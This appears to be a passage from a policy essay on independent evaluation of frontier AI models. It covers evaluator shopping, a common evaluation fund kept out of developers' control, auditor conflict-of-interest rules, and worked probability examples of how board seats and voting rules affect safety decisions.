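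None of these laws settles what happens after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators, courts and insurers to use an evaluator's findings as evidence and decide what to do about them. This keeps evaluators out of decisions they have no mandate to make, but it works only if a regulator has the power to act. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government would very rarely be able to use an override with that trigger, and by the time a risk is imminent, it could be too late to act.

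### Who governs the evaluation fund

A licence determines who may evaluate a model, but somebody still has to choose the evaluator for each job. If the developer chooses, it can look for a lenient one. Suppose each licensed evaluator has a 0.7 chance of finding a serious problem, independently of the others. A developer that quietly tried three of them and used only the most favourable report would have to disclose the problem only if all three found it:

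0.7³ = 0.34

The public becomes half as likely to hear about the problem, even though every evaluator is competent and honest. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities could try another rating agency.

One proposal would make companies pay into a common fund and keep them out of its management. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separate administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. The administrator wouldn't see the findings. Companies could give technical advice on what an evaluation should involve, and object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but would have no vote on assignments.

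The fund is meant to take power over evaluations away from developers, so the proposal bars companies from governing it. A developer with a seat on the board could regain most of that power by favouring lenient evaluators, cutting the budget for difficult tests or delaying payment to a critic. Kalkar and colleagues exclude evaluators too, since they would be awarding contracts to themselves. They also want a reserve to pay for retests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

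Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that do this kind of evaluation and might receive money from the fund, so they have a stake in the proposal. The paper proposes that an "independently selected" committee with fixed terms and recusal rules oversee assignments, but it leaves some of the hardest questions open, including the committee's size, its voting threshold and who would select it.

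Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want no AI company's money to influence the standards that define a safe model, and would spend industry funds on shared testing equipment instead. Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the money than with where it comes from. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the body that inspects their auditors but have gained little control over it, which supports Kalkar's position. Still, funding the writing of standards from outside the AI industry would be a useful extra precaution, and writing them should cost much less than testing.

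*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they are partly proposing rules for themselves.

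Disclosure rules don't settle which interests should disqualify someone. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from earlier research that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. The rule is easy to apply, but it could exclude many of the best candidates, because people who have worked for an AI developer often own shares in it that they can't always sell. It also doesn't cover shares in a competitor, and the studies of drug panels suggest that those ties can matter too.

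### A board of twelve

Suppose a board with four seats for developers and eight for other people is considering a needed safety change, such as a longer testing period before release. All four developers oppose the change, and each of the other eight members independently has a 0.7 chance of supporting it. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the sponsors has published a seat count or a voting rule.

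If the change needs seven of the twelve votes, at least seven of the eight other members must support it. The chance of adoption is:

8 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3 + 0.7⁸ = 0.26

The table compares this rule with three others. It also covers two kinds of needless change, which each of the eight supports with probability 0.3. The developers oppose one because it would cost them money and favour the other because it would mostly burden their rivals.

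| Rule | Needed change, developers opposed | Needless change, developers opposed | Needless change, developers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven votes of twelve | 26% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Eight votes of twelve | 6% | Under 0.1% | 19% |
| Developers recused, five votes of eight | 81% | 6% | 6% |
| Seven votes of twelve, including a majority of the developers | 0% | 0% | 45% |

The last column quantifies the cartel objection. With four votes certain, the developers need only three more to pass a rule that keeps out competitors. Recusing them protects the public and the smaller companies, but it also subjects the developers to a few more needless rules.

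Losing the developers' knowledge would have to lower each remaining member's chance of supporting the needed change from 0.7 to about 0.45 to cancel the gain over the seven-vote rule.

Developers also compete with one another, so they may not all vote the same way. If one of the four supported the needed change, its chance of passing with seven votes would rise from 26 to 55 percent. If two did, the chance would be 81 percent, the same as with all four recused. A company that already meets a proposed standard has a good reason to vote for it, and a board's designers could encourage this by requiring recorded votes. If a majority of the developers must agree, two opponents could still block the change.

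The board's ability to stop a release also depends on the default outcome. Suppose the board is deciding whether to release a dangerous model, the four developers always vote for release, and each of the other members has a 0.7 chance of opposing it. The board stops the release 26 percent of the time if blocking it takes seven votes, but 55 percent of the time if approving it takes seven. Hassabis's plan would switch from release by default to no release by default when testing became mandatory, provided that the board, not the developer, decided whether a model had passed.

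Recusing the developers would give a needed change a 36 percent chance of passing, rather than 81 percent, if the developers could fill the other eight seats with deferential people who each had a 50 percent chance of supporting it.
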